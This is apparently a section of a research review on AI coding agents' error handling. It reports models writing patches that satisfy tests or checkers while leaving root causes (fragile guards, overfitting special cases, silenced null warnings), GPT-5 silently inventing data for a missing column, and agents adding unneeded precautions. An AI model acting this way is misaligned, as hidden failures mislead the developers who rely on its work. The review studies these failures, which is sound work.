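*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that about 37.5% of the patches in the first two rows were also "fragile", 1Password's term for a patch that blocks the attacker's route to a dangerous operation but keeps the operation. For example, Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java programs, passed user input to a component that can run code. Both models often patched this by escaping certain characters in the input. The correct fix is to replace the component with a restricted version, because an attacker may find an input that gets past the escaping.

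Fragile patches and error suppression only partly overlap. In the Spring AI attack, the program does exactly what the attacker asks and produces no error, so there is nothing to suppress. An input filter can also be fragile even if it reports an error when it rejects an attack. The study does describe some of its findings in terms close to masking. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes its description of "fragile guard code that satisfied tests" but left the root cause alone. The study doesn't report how many of the fragile patches fit that description.

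The web page 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* puts robust fixes at 17% of all patches, but Keith Hoodlet, one of the paper's authors, told Underhill that they were 17% of the clean fixes, which would be only about 4% of all patches. The web page is probably right, because clean fixes were 26% of all patches, and taking away a little over a third of them leaves about 17%.

The models did much worse with wrong guidance than with none. According to Underhill, they fixed the vulnerability 65.0% of the time with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance, and often followed wrong instructions even when their own test runs contradicted them. 1Password's summary compares 31% for correct guidance with 15% for wrong guidance, but these figures may not be comparable, because the 31% counts only clean fixes and the 15% appears to count fixes of any kind. Bug reports commonly name the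 wrong function as the cause, and this evidence suggests that a model will often patch that function.

The grading is the study's main weakness. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that accuses the company of deceiving the public, cites the paper's own description of it. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' judgment 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches reintroduced a known bug from the first official fix, and the graders flagged it in 24 of those. This evidence falls well short of supporting the accusation of deceit, since the paper itself reported the problem. But if the account is accurate, the 26.0% figure is rough and probably too high for the Linux patches.

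1Password has a commercial interest in the subject, and its research page advertises its products below the results. In an October update, the company conceded that its setup may have limited what the agents could do. It also released all 6,480 patches, so others can regrade them.

### Counting passes without reading the patches

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) analyzes 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities from the Vul4J benchmark. The model received the vulnerable code and the type of vulnerability, and wrote a new version without running anything. The paper's introduction names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash, released around the start of 2025, but the description of the experiment names Gemini 3.0 Flash, from the end of that year. Either way, it was a small, fast model working without the tools that coding agents have.

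Of the patches, 24.8% passed both the attack replay and the project's tests, 51.4% failed both, and 13.2% didn't compile. Another 10.3% passed the project's tests but left the attack working, and one patch stopped the attack but broke a test. The 51.4% is less bad than it sounds, because a single failed test counted as failing the project's tests, and the median patch passed 99.9% of them.

None of these groups isolates masking patches. A masking patch that blocked the replayed attack would not be in the 10.3%, where the attack still works. If it also kept the tests passing, it would be among the 24.8% that Al-Maamari counts as correct. Nobody read those 79 patches for symptom fixes, so the study doesn't measure how common they are.

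The result for permission bugs is still relevant to code like `can_read`. Of the 20 patches for these bugs, 7 (35%) passed the project's tests but left the vulnerability unfixed, more than three times the overall share. These 20 patches covered only four vulnerabilities.

### Why the rates differ

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, provides the best comparison with the expert ratings. The team ran ten combinations of agent and model on 63 vulnerabilities from a competition held by DARPA, the American defense research agency, and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. They found 145 patches that passed the automated checks but were wrong, which was 20% to 40% of the passing patches, depending on the combination.

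| Study | Measured | Out of | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Codex | 22% symptom fixes | Patches that passed replay, tests and fuzzing | Three raters |
| Wang and colleagues, Kumushi | 15% symptom fixes | Patches that passed replay, tests and fuzzing | Three raters |
| Team Atlanta | 20% to 40% wrong for any reason | Patches that passed replay and tests | Reviewers |
| Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 15% equivalent to the developers' fix | All bugs attempted | Crash test and a language model |
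| 1Password | 54% left or added a vulnerability | All attempts except 400 | Language models |
| Al-Maamari | 75% failed a check | All attempts | Tests |

Much of the spread comes from the use of different denominators. 1Password's 26% is a share of all attempts. Measured that way, Codex wrote root-cause fixes for 119 of 178 bugs (67%) in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and Kumushi did so for 72%. The remaining gap likely has several causes. 1Password picked bugs that need changes in several places and gave the models wrong information in some of the prompts, while Wang and colleagues used older, public bugs for which the model may have seen the fix.

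Models may remember the fixes for older bugs. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fix. A model that remembers the real fix doesn't need to add a guard, so tests on old bugs probably underestimate how often models write symptom fixes for new ones. Huang and colleagues found a difference in this direction, with Gemini 3 Pro matching the developers' fix for 16.7% of the kernel bugs fixed before its training data ended and 13.6% of those fixed later.

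The rates also depend on what is being counted, since a patch can be wrong for many reasons other than hiding an error. Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches into overlapping groups. The largest group, with 55 patches, changed or broke something the program was supposed to do, while 38 patches treated a symptom. Between about 500 and 630 patches passed the checks, so symptom fixes were roughly 6% to 8% of them, less than half the rate in the expert ratings. Part of the difference arises because the patches were classified differently. Team Atlanta put 28 weak or incomplete guards in a separate group, and Wang and colleagues would call some of those symptom fixes.

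Newer models do better on the same bugs. *SoK* (2026), a review of the DARPA competition, found by manual review that 20 of 53 passing patches (38%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were wrong when the agent ran a model from early 2025. A year later, about 20% of passing patches were wrong for the best combinations in Team Atlanta's test. Two of the systems built for the competition had already reached 16% and 21% in 2025. *SoK* links their better results to extra attack inputs, fuzzing after the patch, or a model that reviews the patch before submission.

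## Experiments on how models respond to error messages and nulls

A model may write a vulnerability patch that treats only the symptom because it has a habit of silencing errors, because the bug was too difficult, or because the report named the wrong function. Smaller tasks help to separate these explanations, since the experimenter controls what the model sees and knows in advance what a good response would be.

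### A column that doesn't exist

Jamie Twiss described the simplest of these tests in an IEEE Spectrum article of January 2026. He gave several models a short Python program that reads a table and uses a column called `index_value`, which the table doesn't have. He also gave them the resulting error message, and asked for corrected code with no commentary. In outline, the program looks like this:

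```python
table = read_csv("data.csv")
table["new"] = table["index_value"] + 1    # error: no such column
```

No edit to the program can supply the missing data. The best available answer brings the problem to the user's attention, for example by printing the names of the columns that do exist. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mostly gave answers that exposed the problem. In all ten of its trials, GPT-5 used the row index instead, which is the number of each row in the table:

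```python
table["new"] = table.index + 1
```

The error is gone, and the new column contains row numbers. If `index_value` was supposed to hold a price index, every later calculation that uses it will be wrong, without any warning in the output. The patch contains no exception handler or guard, so a scanner that looks for empty handlers would not flag it.

The column's name may explain part of the result. In *Newer AI Coding Assistants Are Failing in Insidious Ways* (2026), a forum thread about the article, a commenter points out that somebody could easily write `index_value` when they meant the value of the index. If the programmer meant that, GPT-5 guessed correctly. This explanation would not work for a column with a name like `customer_age`.

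The same commenter objects that asking for a fix without an explanation is asking for a bad fix. The instruction rules out the easiest way to report the problem. It can't fully explain the difference between the models, since they all received it and could still report the problem in a code comment or a clearer exception. But a newer model may follow such an instruction more strictly than an older one, in which case the test partly measures obedience.

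GPT-5 made this substitution in all ten trials. If the trials were independent, its true rate on this prompt is at least 69%, with 95% confidence. Ten repeats of one prompt can't show how often GPT-5 invents data for other missing columns. The model is also old by now, as OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by the summer of 2026. Repeating the test on current models, with several column names and with explanations allowed in half the trials, would take an afternoon.

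### Warnings about nulls

Error messages can also come from tools that don't run the program. A static nullness checker reads the source code and warns wherever a null might reach an operation that can't handle it. Such a checker for Python would flag the last line of `can_read`, and the guard that lets Ben in during an outage would remove the warning. Here a masking patch has to pass the checker instead of the tests.

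Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, used NullAway, a checker for Java that Uber developed. Programmers can satisfy it in many places by adding an annotation that declares a value nullable, and an existing tool adds these automatically. In 12 open-source projects, 1,119 warnings were left over that annotations alone couldn't resolve. The researchers had GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode off, work on each warning in three ways:

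- The single prompt contained the warning and the surrounding code, and the model answered once.
- mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent, could explore the project, edit any file, and run the build and the checker.
- NullRepair, the researchers' own system, leads the model through a flowchart. It asks whether the warning is a false alarm, tries an annotation, and then looks for places where the project already handles the same value safely and shows them to the model as examples.

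They then applied the patches that removed their target warnings without causing new ones, and ran the projects' 15,003 tests, which they had held back until then.

| Method | Warnings removed | Tests that failed | Projects with a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 72% | 18.8% | 8 of 12 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 8.2% | 8 of 12 |
| NullRepair | 63% | 0.2% | 2 of 12 |

NullRepair scores lowest of the three when judged by the checker alone. Karimipour and colleagues attribute the other methods' higher scores mainly to guards and `throw` statements (which raise exceptions in Java) that silence the warning without addressing its cause. They give examples but no count, so neither 72% nor 78% is the share of patches that mask the error.

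The percentages of failed tests are also a poor guide to how many patches were wrong, because one bad edit in widely used code can break hundreds of tests. About half of the agent's 1,233 failures were in one project, jadx, and 93% of the single prompt's failures were in three projects. Sparse tests can also hide bad patches. No test failed in libgdx under any method, but that project had 40% of all the warnings and only 98 tests for 97,000 lines of code, so a large share of the patches were hardly tested. The number of projects with a failure is a cruder measure but is less affected by these problems, and it also favors NullRepair.

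One of the examples shows that a model can also make too much noise. Simplified, the function looks up a channel by its number:

```java
Channel getChannel(Descriptor d) {
    for (Channel c : channels)
        if (c.id == d.id) return c;
    return null;                  // warning: result may be null
}
```

With both the single prompt and the agent, the model replaced the last line with a statement that throws an exception. The checker accepts this because it treats the exception as intentional. But another function, `addChannel`, calls `getChannel` to check whether a channel exists and creates one if the result is null. After the patch, every attempt to create a new channel ends in an exception. NullRepair used up its query budget on this warning and proposed no patch, which was the better outcome.

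In a second example, by contrast, a null status in a class that represents a task can mean that nobody has set the status yet. The simpler methods filled in `SCHEDULED` as the default, although a new task isn't necessarily scheduled. In a third example, the single-prompt patch deleted the line in a method called `clear` that resets a field to null, so the object keeps the old value after `clear` runs.

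Karimipour and colleagues examined 75 warnings that all three methods had removed and inferred from the reviewers' comments that 42 were false alarms, where the value could never be null at that point. The right response to a false alarm is to tell the checker that the value is safe, which in NullAway takes a special cast that doesn't change the program's behavior. Reviewers ranked NullRepair's patch above both others in 28 cases, in 21 of them because it had recognized a false alarm.

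So silencing a warning can be the correct fix, but NullRepair also misclassified 6 of the 33 real problems as false alarms. In those places the team loses only the advance warning, because the cast adds no fallback and the program can still crash visibly.

Three of the paper's authors rated the patches for these 75 warnings without knowing which method had produced them. They considered 39% of NullRepair's patches likely to be acceptable to a developer, compared with 24% of the agent's and 21% of the single prompt's. Their independent ratings agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.18), and they resolved disagreements by discussion, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. They rated 40% of NullRepair's patches as likely unacceptable, even though its patches had broken almost no tests.

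NullRepair copies what the project already does, which carries its own risk. In the paper's leading example, a program moves something to the center of a user's map, and the map may be null. A model given a plain prompt skips the move when the map is null. NullRepair finds another class that returns the point (-1, -1) when there is no map, and writes a patch that moves to (-1, -1). Karimipour and colleagues prefer this patch because it follows the project's convention. But the other class's caller might recognize (-1, -1) as a sign that there is no map, whereas the patch treats it as a real position. In the policy example, the same search might find a function that treats a missing policy as public, and the model would copy that security hole into `can_read`.

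### One fact that makes a guard unnecessary

The false alarms raise the question of whether a model would leave out a guard if the project showed that the failure couldn't happen. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ParanoiaEval* with 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source Python and Go projects. The tasks in each pair differ in only one fact, which makes some precaution unnecessary in one version and is missing or reversed in the other. The fact is always a statement about the world, such as which version of Python the project supports, and never an order like "don't add checks".

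In one pair, the agent has to replace an old way of counting the 1s in a binary number with a newer built-in method:

```python
bin(bitmap).count("1")     # before
bitmap.bit_count()         # after, needs Python 3.10
```

In the first version of the task, the project's declared minimum Python version is 3.10, so an agent that adds a fallback for older versions is guarding against something that can't occur. In the second version, according to a note in the file, another tool uses the same code with Python 3.8, so the fallback would be reasonable.

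Luo and colleagues ran eight models three times on every task, for a total of 9,600 runs. The Claude models worked in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. Even when the deciding fact was present, the agents took an unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. These precautions include making backups, repeating tests and asking the user to confirm a decision, so this range is weak evidence about guards.

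Guards and fallbacks are mostly in the benchmark's 50 "avoidance" pairs, in which the facts rule out the failure. In 28 of these pairs, the typical unnecessary precaution is a null check, a broad exception handler, a silent default, a fallback for an unsupported version, or a second check of something the type system already guarantees. In the other 22, it is mostly a backup, a lock or a retry. The last column below is calculated from the relative reductions that Luo and colleagues report.

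| Model | Any unnecessary precaution, all pairs | Avoidance pairs, fact present | Avoidance pairs, fact absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 48.7% | about 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 42.7% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 30.7% | about 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.7% | 28.7% | about 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0% | 28.0% | about 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2% | 26.7% | about 45% |
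| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 23.3% | about 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 12.7% | about 15% |

On average, the agents took the precaution in 30.2% of avoidance runs when the fact ruled it out and in 39.2% when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved the same either way. Sonnet 4.6 has the best score mainly because it seldom adds any protection, so its low rate is weak evidence that it judges the situation well.

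The 30.2% covers all 50 pairs, and Luo and colleagues don't separate guards from backups within the group. The average rate for the 28 pairs that invite guards and similar checks could be as high as 54%, if every unnecessary precaution was in those pairs, or much lower than 30%.

Agents reacted far more to limits on how much checking the user wanted. When the instruction set such a limit, for example by saying that running one test file was enough, the rate of excess checking fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come partly from where the information was. The limits were in the instruction, which the agent always reads, while most of the facts about impossible failures were in the project's files. The result therefore doesn't establish that models find it harder to leave out a guard than to stop testing. Testing the same fact in both places would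 show whether its location matters.

More capable models didn't add fewer unnecessary precautions. Opus 5 completed more tasks than any other Claude model in the experiment and had by far the highest rate of unnecessary precautions, although the correlation between the two measures across all eight models isn't statistically significant. The task's own tests didn't help identify these precautions. Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 92.7% passed, compared with about 94% of all runs in which the fact was present.

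GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, judged the runs. This seems to have had little effect on the results. Its judgments matched human labels in 96.5% of 200 cases, and when Claude Sonnet 5 rejudged two thirds of the relevant runs, the rates for each model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

An unneeded guard can't hide an error as long as it stays unneeded. The fallback for Python 3.8 would compute the same number by the old method, so it mainly adds clutter. Developers object to clutter, though. Luo and colleagues asked 20 developers to rate finished runs. On the avoidance tasks, they would have accepted 45% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution without changes, compared with 78% of the runs without one. A null check that silently returns a default is more dangerous, because a later change to the program may let a null through, and the check will then hide the new bug.

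The benchmark measures only unnecessary precautions. An agent that never adds a guard would get a perfect score, and the tests wouldn't penalize it for omitting a guard that is needed. In the Python example, the reference solution is the same two-line change in both versions of the task, although the other tool would crash on it under Python 3.8. A low rate in the table therefore doesn't mean that a model adds guards where they are needed.

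### Extra and wrong conditions in patches

ParanoiaEval's tasks mostly ask for small, well-defined changes. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for unneeded conditions in bug fixes, among many other kinds of mistake. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair 832 Java bugs from Defects4J. The models saw the functions the developers had changed and a selection of tests, but couldn't run anything. Two of the researchers read 812 of the patches and compared them with the developers' fixes.

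They found repair hallucinations in 590 of the 812 patches (72.7%). They use the term for any patch that doesn't compile, fails a test, or passes the tests but doesn't do what the developers' fix does. Only the last kind, which the paper calls overfitting, matters for masking.

The paper reports that overfitting patches make up 16.38% of the hallucinations, but the figure is probably a share of all 812 patches the researchers read. 133 out of 812 is 16.38%, while no whole number out of the 590 patches with hallucinations gives that percentage. The share of passing patches that are wrong is more useful. The 222 patches without a hallucination all passed the tests, since failing would have counted as a hallucination. Adding the 133 overfitting patches gives 355 passing patches, of which 37% were wrong. If 16.38% is a share of the hallucinations after all, about 30% were wrong. Either figure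 is within the range that Team Atlanta found for vulnerability patches, though the bugs, models and tests were all different.

Three of the paper's categories concern conditions:

| Category | What the patch does | Patches | Passes the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous conditional logic | Makes roughly the right fix but adds a check or special case that the developers' fix doesn't need | 14 | May pass or fail |
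| Incorrect boundary check | Edits the right place but makes the condition too broad, too narrow or simply wrong | 20 | May pass or fail |
| Test-specific heuristic | Adds a narrow special case that fits the failing test | 12 | Always |

The case that most clearly resembles a masking patch is in the last category. In the charting library JFreeChart, copying an empty series of data points crashed because the code tried to get points 0 through -1. The developers rewrote the copying method to duplicate the series object and its list of data. Claude kept the old method and added a special case for an empty series. Claude's patch stops the crash and passes the tests, but copying a series still doesn't work as the developers intended.

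An extra condition can also make a program skip something. To fix a bug in the Closure compiler, the developers made a function do nothing for the keyword `this`. GPT-5 made the same change but also made the function do nothing for a second kind of expression, which removed any error it might have reported there. Claude made the opposite mistake in another Closure bug. The developers had loosened a condition so that it also held when a certain setting was on, but Claude removed the condition, so the code it controlled always ran.

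These three categories contain 46 patches, or 8% of the hallucinations, but there may be more masking patches, because the first two categories apply only when the patch is in the right place. A guard placed where the program crashes, when the cause is elsewhere, would count as incorrect causal localization, the largest category with 271 patches. The guard in `can_read` would belong there. The paper doesn't report how many of the 271 are guards.

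Cai and colleagues found only one patch whose main fault was a missing guard, compared with 14 that had an unnecessary condition. They classified each patch under a single heading, so some of the patches listed as having an unsuitable repair strategy may also lack guards.

The experiment also offers some evidence on whether seeing a failing test helps. For 404 bugs, the tests didn't fit in one prompt, so the researchers split them across several, only some of which included a test that exposes the bug. For 59 bugs, GPT-5 produced a passing patch only when it saw such a test, and for 36, only when it didn't. For DeepSeek-R1 the numbers were 47 and 40, a difference that could easily be chance. For Claude they were 17 and 50, so it did better without the failing test.

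A bug counted as repaired if any of its prompts led to a passing patch. Most tests don't expose the bug, so there were probably more prompts without a failing test than with one. This imbalance could explain Claude's otherwise odd result, and the benefit for GPT-5 may be larger than the difference between 59 and 36. A fairer comparison would give every bug the same number of attempts with and without the failing test.

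### What a null means

Whether a guard is useful depends on what the null or error means at that point in the program. The experiments show a different mistake for each meaning.

| What the null or error means | Suitable response | Mistake in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it can't occur here | Leave the code alone | A fallback for a version of Python that the project doesn't support |
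| A normal answer, such as "no channel yet" | Handle it as that answer | An exception that stops the program from creating channels |
| Something has failed or is missing | Report it | Row numbers in place of the missing column |

A model that doesn't know which of these applies can't avoid all the mistakes just by becoming more cautious or less cautious. Blanket instructions don't solve this either. OpenAI's advice to forbid silent defaults would have ruled out GPT-5's use of row numbers, but a model that followed it by throwing an exception at every null would repeat the mistake with `getChannel`.

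The evidence is much better for unneeded protection than for concealed failure. ParanoiaEval measured unneeded protection over thousands of runs with recent models. The evidence for concealment consists of ten answers to one prompt, a few examples from the Java projects, and 12 patches that fit only the failing test. The paired design would work for concealment too. Two versions of the `can_read` task could differ only in whether, according to the project's documentation, `None` always means "no policy" or can also mean "the store is down". A model that handled the difference correctly would write code that lets Ben in under the first version, but refuses him and reports an error under the second.

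## What public repositories show

Public repositories, where open-source projects keep their code and its history, help show how often error suppression ends up in software that people use. Experiments on chosen tasks can't show this. Repositories also contain millions of error handlers that people wrote before language models could program, which provide the human baseline needed to interpret a count of suppressed errors in AI-written code.

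### How people handle errors

Kery, Le Goues and Myers (2016), in *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*, analyzed 12.3 million Java exception handlers (`catch` blocks) from GitHub projects, excluding test code. Of these handlers, 12.4% were empty, another 10% only printed a stack trace, and at least 10% only wrote to a log. Half of the values that handlers returned were `false` or null, which a caller can easily mistake for an ordinary answer, as happens with `load_policy`. The general type `Exception`, which the catch-all patch uses, made up 26% of all exceptions caught.

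The projects range from large applications to student homework. Popular editors such as Eclipse fill in a new handler with a line that prints the error, and many programmers may have left it there. *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling*, a study of 32 Java applications, found good uses for empty handlers and for catching the general exception type. Kery and colleagues count both empty handlers and those that only print the error as swallowing it. Together these make up about 22% of handlers, and swallowing the error is a mistake in some smaller share.

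Faulty error handling can cause severe damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems. They called 48 of them catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software had signaled a survivable error and then handled it badly. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling.

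In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error. One of these failures occurred in HBase, a database that splits a table when it grows too large. HBase removed the record of the old table section, and then a file system fault made the split fail. The handler logged "split failed" and carried on. Users lost data because the old section was gone and the new ones didn't exist. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler try again.

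Nearly all of the handlers that ignored an error logged it, so most of these cases are not error suppression as defined here. They resemble the version of `can_read` that logs the outage and lets Ben in anyway. The logs may not have helped much at the time. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures, the median failure produced 824 log messages, even with a minimal setup.

Stopping too readily also caused outages. In 8% of the catastrophic failures, a handler caught exceptions too broadly and shut everything down. In the file system HDFS, a handler meant to stop a storage machine running an incompatible version caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the coordinating machine brought down every storage machine in the cluster.

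Yuan and colleagues point out that errors a program handled correctly never became failures for them to study, so the 92% doesn't mean that most error handling is bad. Their sample also depends on users noticing and reporting problems, so it probably contains too few silent failures.

### Comparing files from agents and people

Most research on agents' work in public repositories uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject) from five coding agents, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Studies that agree are therefore often based on the same code. Much of that code is also old by now, because several studies use a version of the dataset released in November 2025.

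Parris used AIDev for the most direct comparison of how AI and human code handle errors. He ran his rule-based scanner on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 from pull requests with no sign of AI involvement. He chose the human files from a pool of 1,636 to match the agents' files in language and size, taking at most four from any one repository. A smaller pilot had used human files from repositories with no changes since the end of 2021, before coding agents existed.

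| | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Main study, AI | Main study, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 300 | 300 | 955 | 955 |
| Repositories | 126 | 21 | 135 | 279 |
| High-severity findings per file | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Findings of any severity | 252 | 279 | 1,196 | 914 |

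In the main study, the agents' files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as the human files, and more in each of the three languages. The pilot results were much less clear. JavaScript was the only language in which the agents' files had many more findings, and the human files had more findings overall. In TypeScript, the human files seemed worse, but one file accounted for 22 of their 32 high-severity findings. Without that file, the human rate falls to 0.10.

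The scanner's separate checks give a better idea of what differed:

| Check in the main study | AI failures | Human failures |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed or overly broad exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safety relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that confuse "nothing" with "failed" | 30 | 32 |

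These are probably counts of files, since there are fewer failures than individual findings. If so, about 28% of the agents' files failed the exception check, compared with 19% of the human files. The two groups were nearly equal on fallbacks and on ambiguous returns, the check that looks for defects like the one in `load_policy`. The comparison therefore supports the claim that agents' code swallows exceptions more often, but not that it conceals failure more often in every way.

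A few projects that swallow errors as a matter of style could account for some of the gap between 28% and 19%. The gap would be far too large to be chance if the files were independent, but programmers tend to repeat themselves within a project. Kery and colleagues found that two handlers were 65% similar on average when they came from the same file, 18% when they came from the same project, and 7% when they came from unrelated projects. The agents' files came from fewer than half as many repositories as the human files. They averaged about seven per repository, so the limit of four evidently didn't apply to them.

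The choice of sample matters. The rate for agents' files was 0.17 findings per file higher in the main study than in the pilot, although both samples came from AIDev and had similar mixes of languages. That difference is almost as large as the 0.19 gap between agents and people in the main study. The main study is better designed and should count for more, but the 1.8 is a rough figure.

Parris, the paper's only author, proposed the hypothesis that feedback training teaches models to hide failure, derived the checks from it, and built the scanner that applies them. The scanner rates severity by fixed rules, and several checks always give the top rating, including one for repeated writes that could duplicate data and one for settings that bypass a safeguard. High-severity findings therefore include more than hidden errors. Nobody judged whether the flagged handlers in the two groups were actually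 wrong. The scanner also mostly reads one file at a time, so it can miss a caller that handles the fallback properly.

The labels on the files are uncertain too. The scanner doesn't identify who wrote a flagged line, and a file that an agent edited may contain older human code. People also use AI without leaving a trace in the pull request. Both problems would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference between agents' and people's code could be larger than the measured one. The files also contain code written for every purpose, so none of these figures is a rate for bug fixes.

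*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) also applies static analysis, which examines code without running it, to AI-written changes in public repositories. It has no human baseline, so it can't show whether agents do worse than human programmers.

### Too many checks or too few

A widely read comparison of AI and human pull requests seems to show the opposite. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026) reports that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions", including null pointers. That would be consistent with models adding defensive checks everywhere. The post is a sponsored article by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, about its own research.

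The original finding, in CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), was the reverse. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests, and AI code "often omits null checks, early returns, guardrails". Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, which summarizes the full report, also says that these gaps nearly doubled and that the risk of null-pointer errors rose similarly. The sponsored post is probably badly worded, since it lists the result among problems that the company found alarming. It also gives the sample as 470 repositories instead of 470 pull requests.

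CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that didn't, and counted an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.45 in the second. It assumed that humans wrote the second group but acknowledges that it couldn't confirm this. It counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so longer AI pull requests would show more issues even if the code were equally good. The company also profits if readers conclude that AI code needs more review.

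Even if the result is correct, it doesn't contradict Parris. A missing null check usually causes a visible crash and a broad handler hides one, but a program can easily have both faults, as the original policy code does. Counting checks doesn't show which ones should be there.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examines pull requests from 489 Python repositories, 9,428 of them by agents, a much larger sample than CodeRabbit's. According to Vaughan's *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel*, the study found that agents' pull requests were about as prone to defects as human ones, or less so, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The study covers defects in general, though, and silent failures are the defects people are least likely to notice and record.

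### Handlers that no test runs

If no test reaches an exception handler, a passing test suite provides no evidence about what the handler does. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests from AIDev. Only 49.6% of those that changed ordinary code also changed tests. The researchers were able to run the project's tests for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, and record which of the agent's added lines the tests executed.

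| Kind of added line | Java lines | Not run by any test | Python lines | Not run by any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `try` and `catch` | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| `if` | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |

In Java, the gap between error handling and other code is very large, but the 86.0% comes from only 43 lines in a few fairly small projects. The Python figure comes from far more code. However, the Python tests missed most lines of every common kind, so error handling was only somewhat worse than the rest.

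There are so few `try` and `catch` lines partly because Dipongkor and colleagues labeled each line by the innermost construct that contains it. A `return None` inside a handler would probably count as a return, so the `try` and `catch` category may contain little more than the lines that open each block. An unexecuted `catch` line still means that no test caused the exception at that point.

Results for bug fixes were similar. In merged fixes that included test changes, tests executed 79.7% of the agent's added lines in Java and 42.9% in Python. The agent's tests raised that coverage in 8 of 29 Java fixes and 25 of 141 Python fixes. In some of the others, existing tests already ran every added line, but this was rare in Python. More often, the agent added tests that exercised other code.

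The study has no human pull requests for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents test their error handling less than people do. People have neglected such testing. In 23% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the error handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the problem.

Running an error handler isn't always enough to test it, as the outage test in the policy example showed. Coverage figures like these therefore measure only the error handling that no test runs, and exclude handlers that tests run without checking the result.

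### What agents write to the log

If agents tended to hide errors, they might log less than people working on the same project. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from 81 repositories, again using data from AIDev.

In 58.4% of the repositories with any logging changes, agents added, edited or removed log statements in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. In 37.7%, they did so in a larger share. In a typical project, agents changed logging about 16% less often. Their pull requests were also smaller, and small changes have fewer places to add logging. Among large pull requests, agents and people wrote almost the same number of log statements per thousand changed lines.

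Agents' logging resembled people's in a little over half of the repositories on the two measures most relevant to error suppression. The share of log statements inside exception-handling code was nearly identical in 58.4% of repositories, and agents used the "error" level at a similar rate to people in 53.2%. The differences were clearer for logging in loops and for routine messages about normal operation, which people wrote more often.

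The result from Ouatiti and colleagues is mild evidence against the idea that agents leave errors out of the log. It isn't a direct test, because they counted where log statements appear, not how many error handlers lack one. For example, if an agent wrote twice as many handlers as a person but logged in only half of them, while the person logged in all of them, both could have the same number of log statements in handlers, even though only the agent had hidden any errors.

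The study also provides evidence on whether telling an agent to report errors works. Ouatiti and colleagues could see a task description or an instruction file for 1,308 agent pull requests, and only 61 of these had an explicit instruction about logging. Agents complied in 5 of the 15 pull requests whose instruction came from the task description, which matches the paper's headline figure of 67% non-compliance. When a repository's instruction file asked for new log statements, agents complied in 3 of 36 cases.

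These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, and the agents may not have read the instruction files. A general rule such as "always log exceptions" also doesn't require a new log statement in a change with no exceptions to handle. Still, nothing here suggests that a line in an instruction file reliably prevents silent handlers.

People made 72.5% of the later repairs to agents' logging. Most of them edited the code without leaving a review comment, so counting complaints in code reviews would miss much of the problem.

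### The missing count for bug fixes

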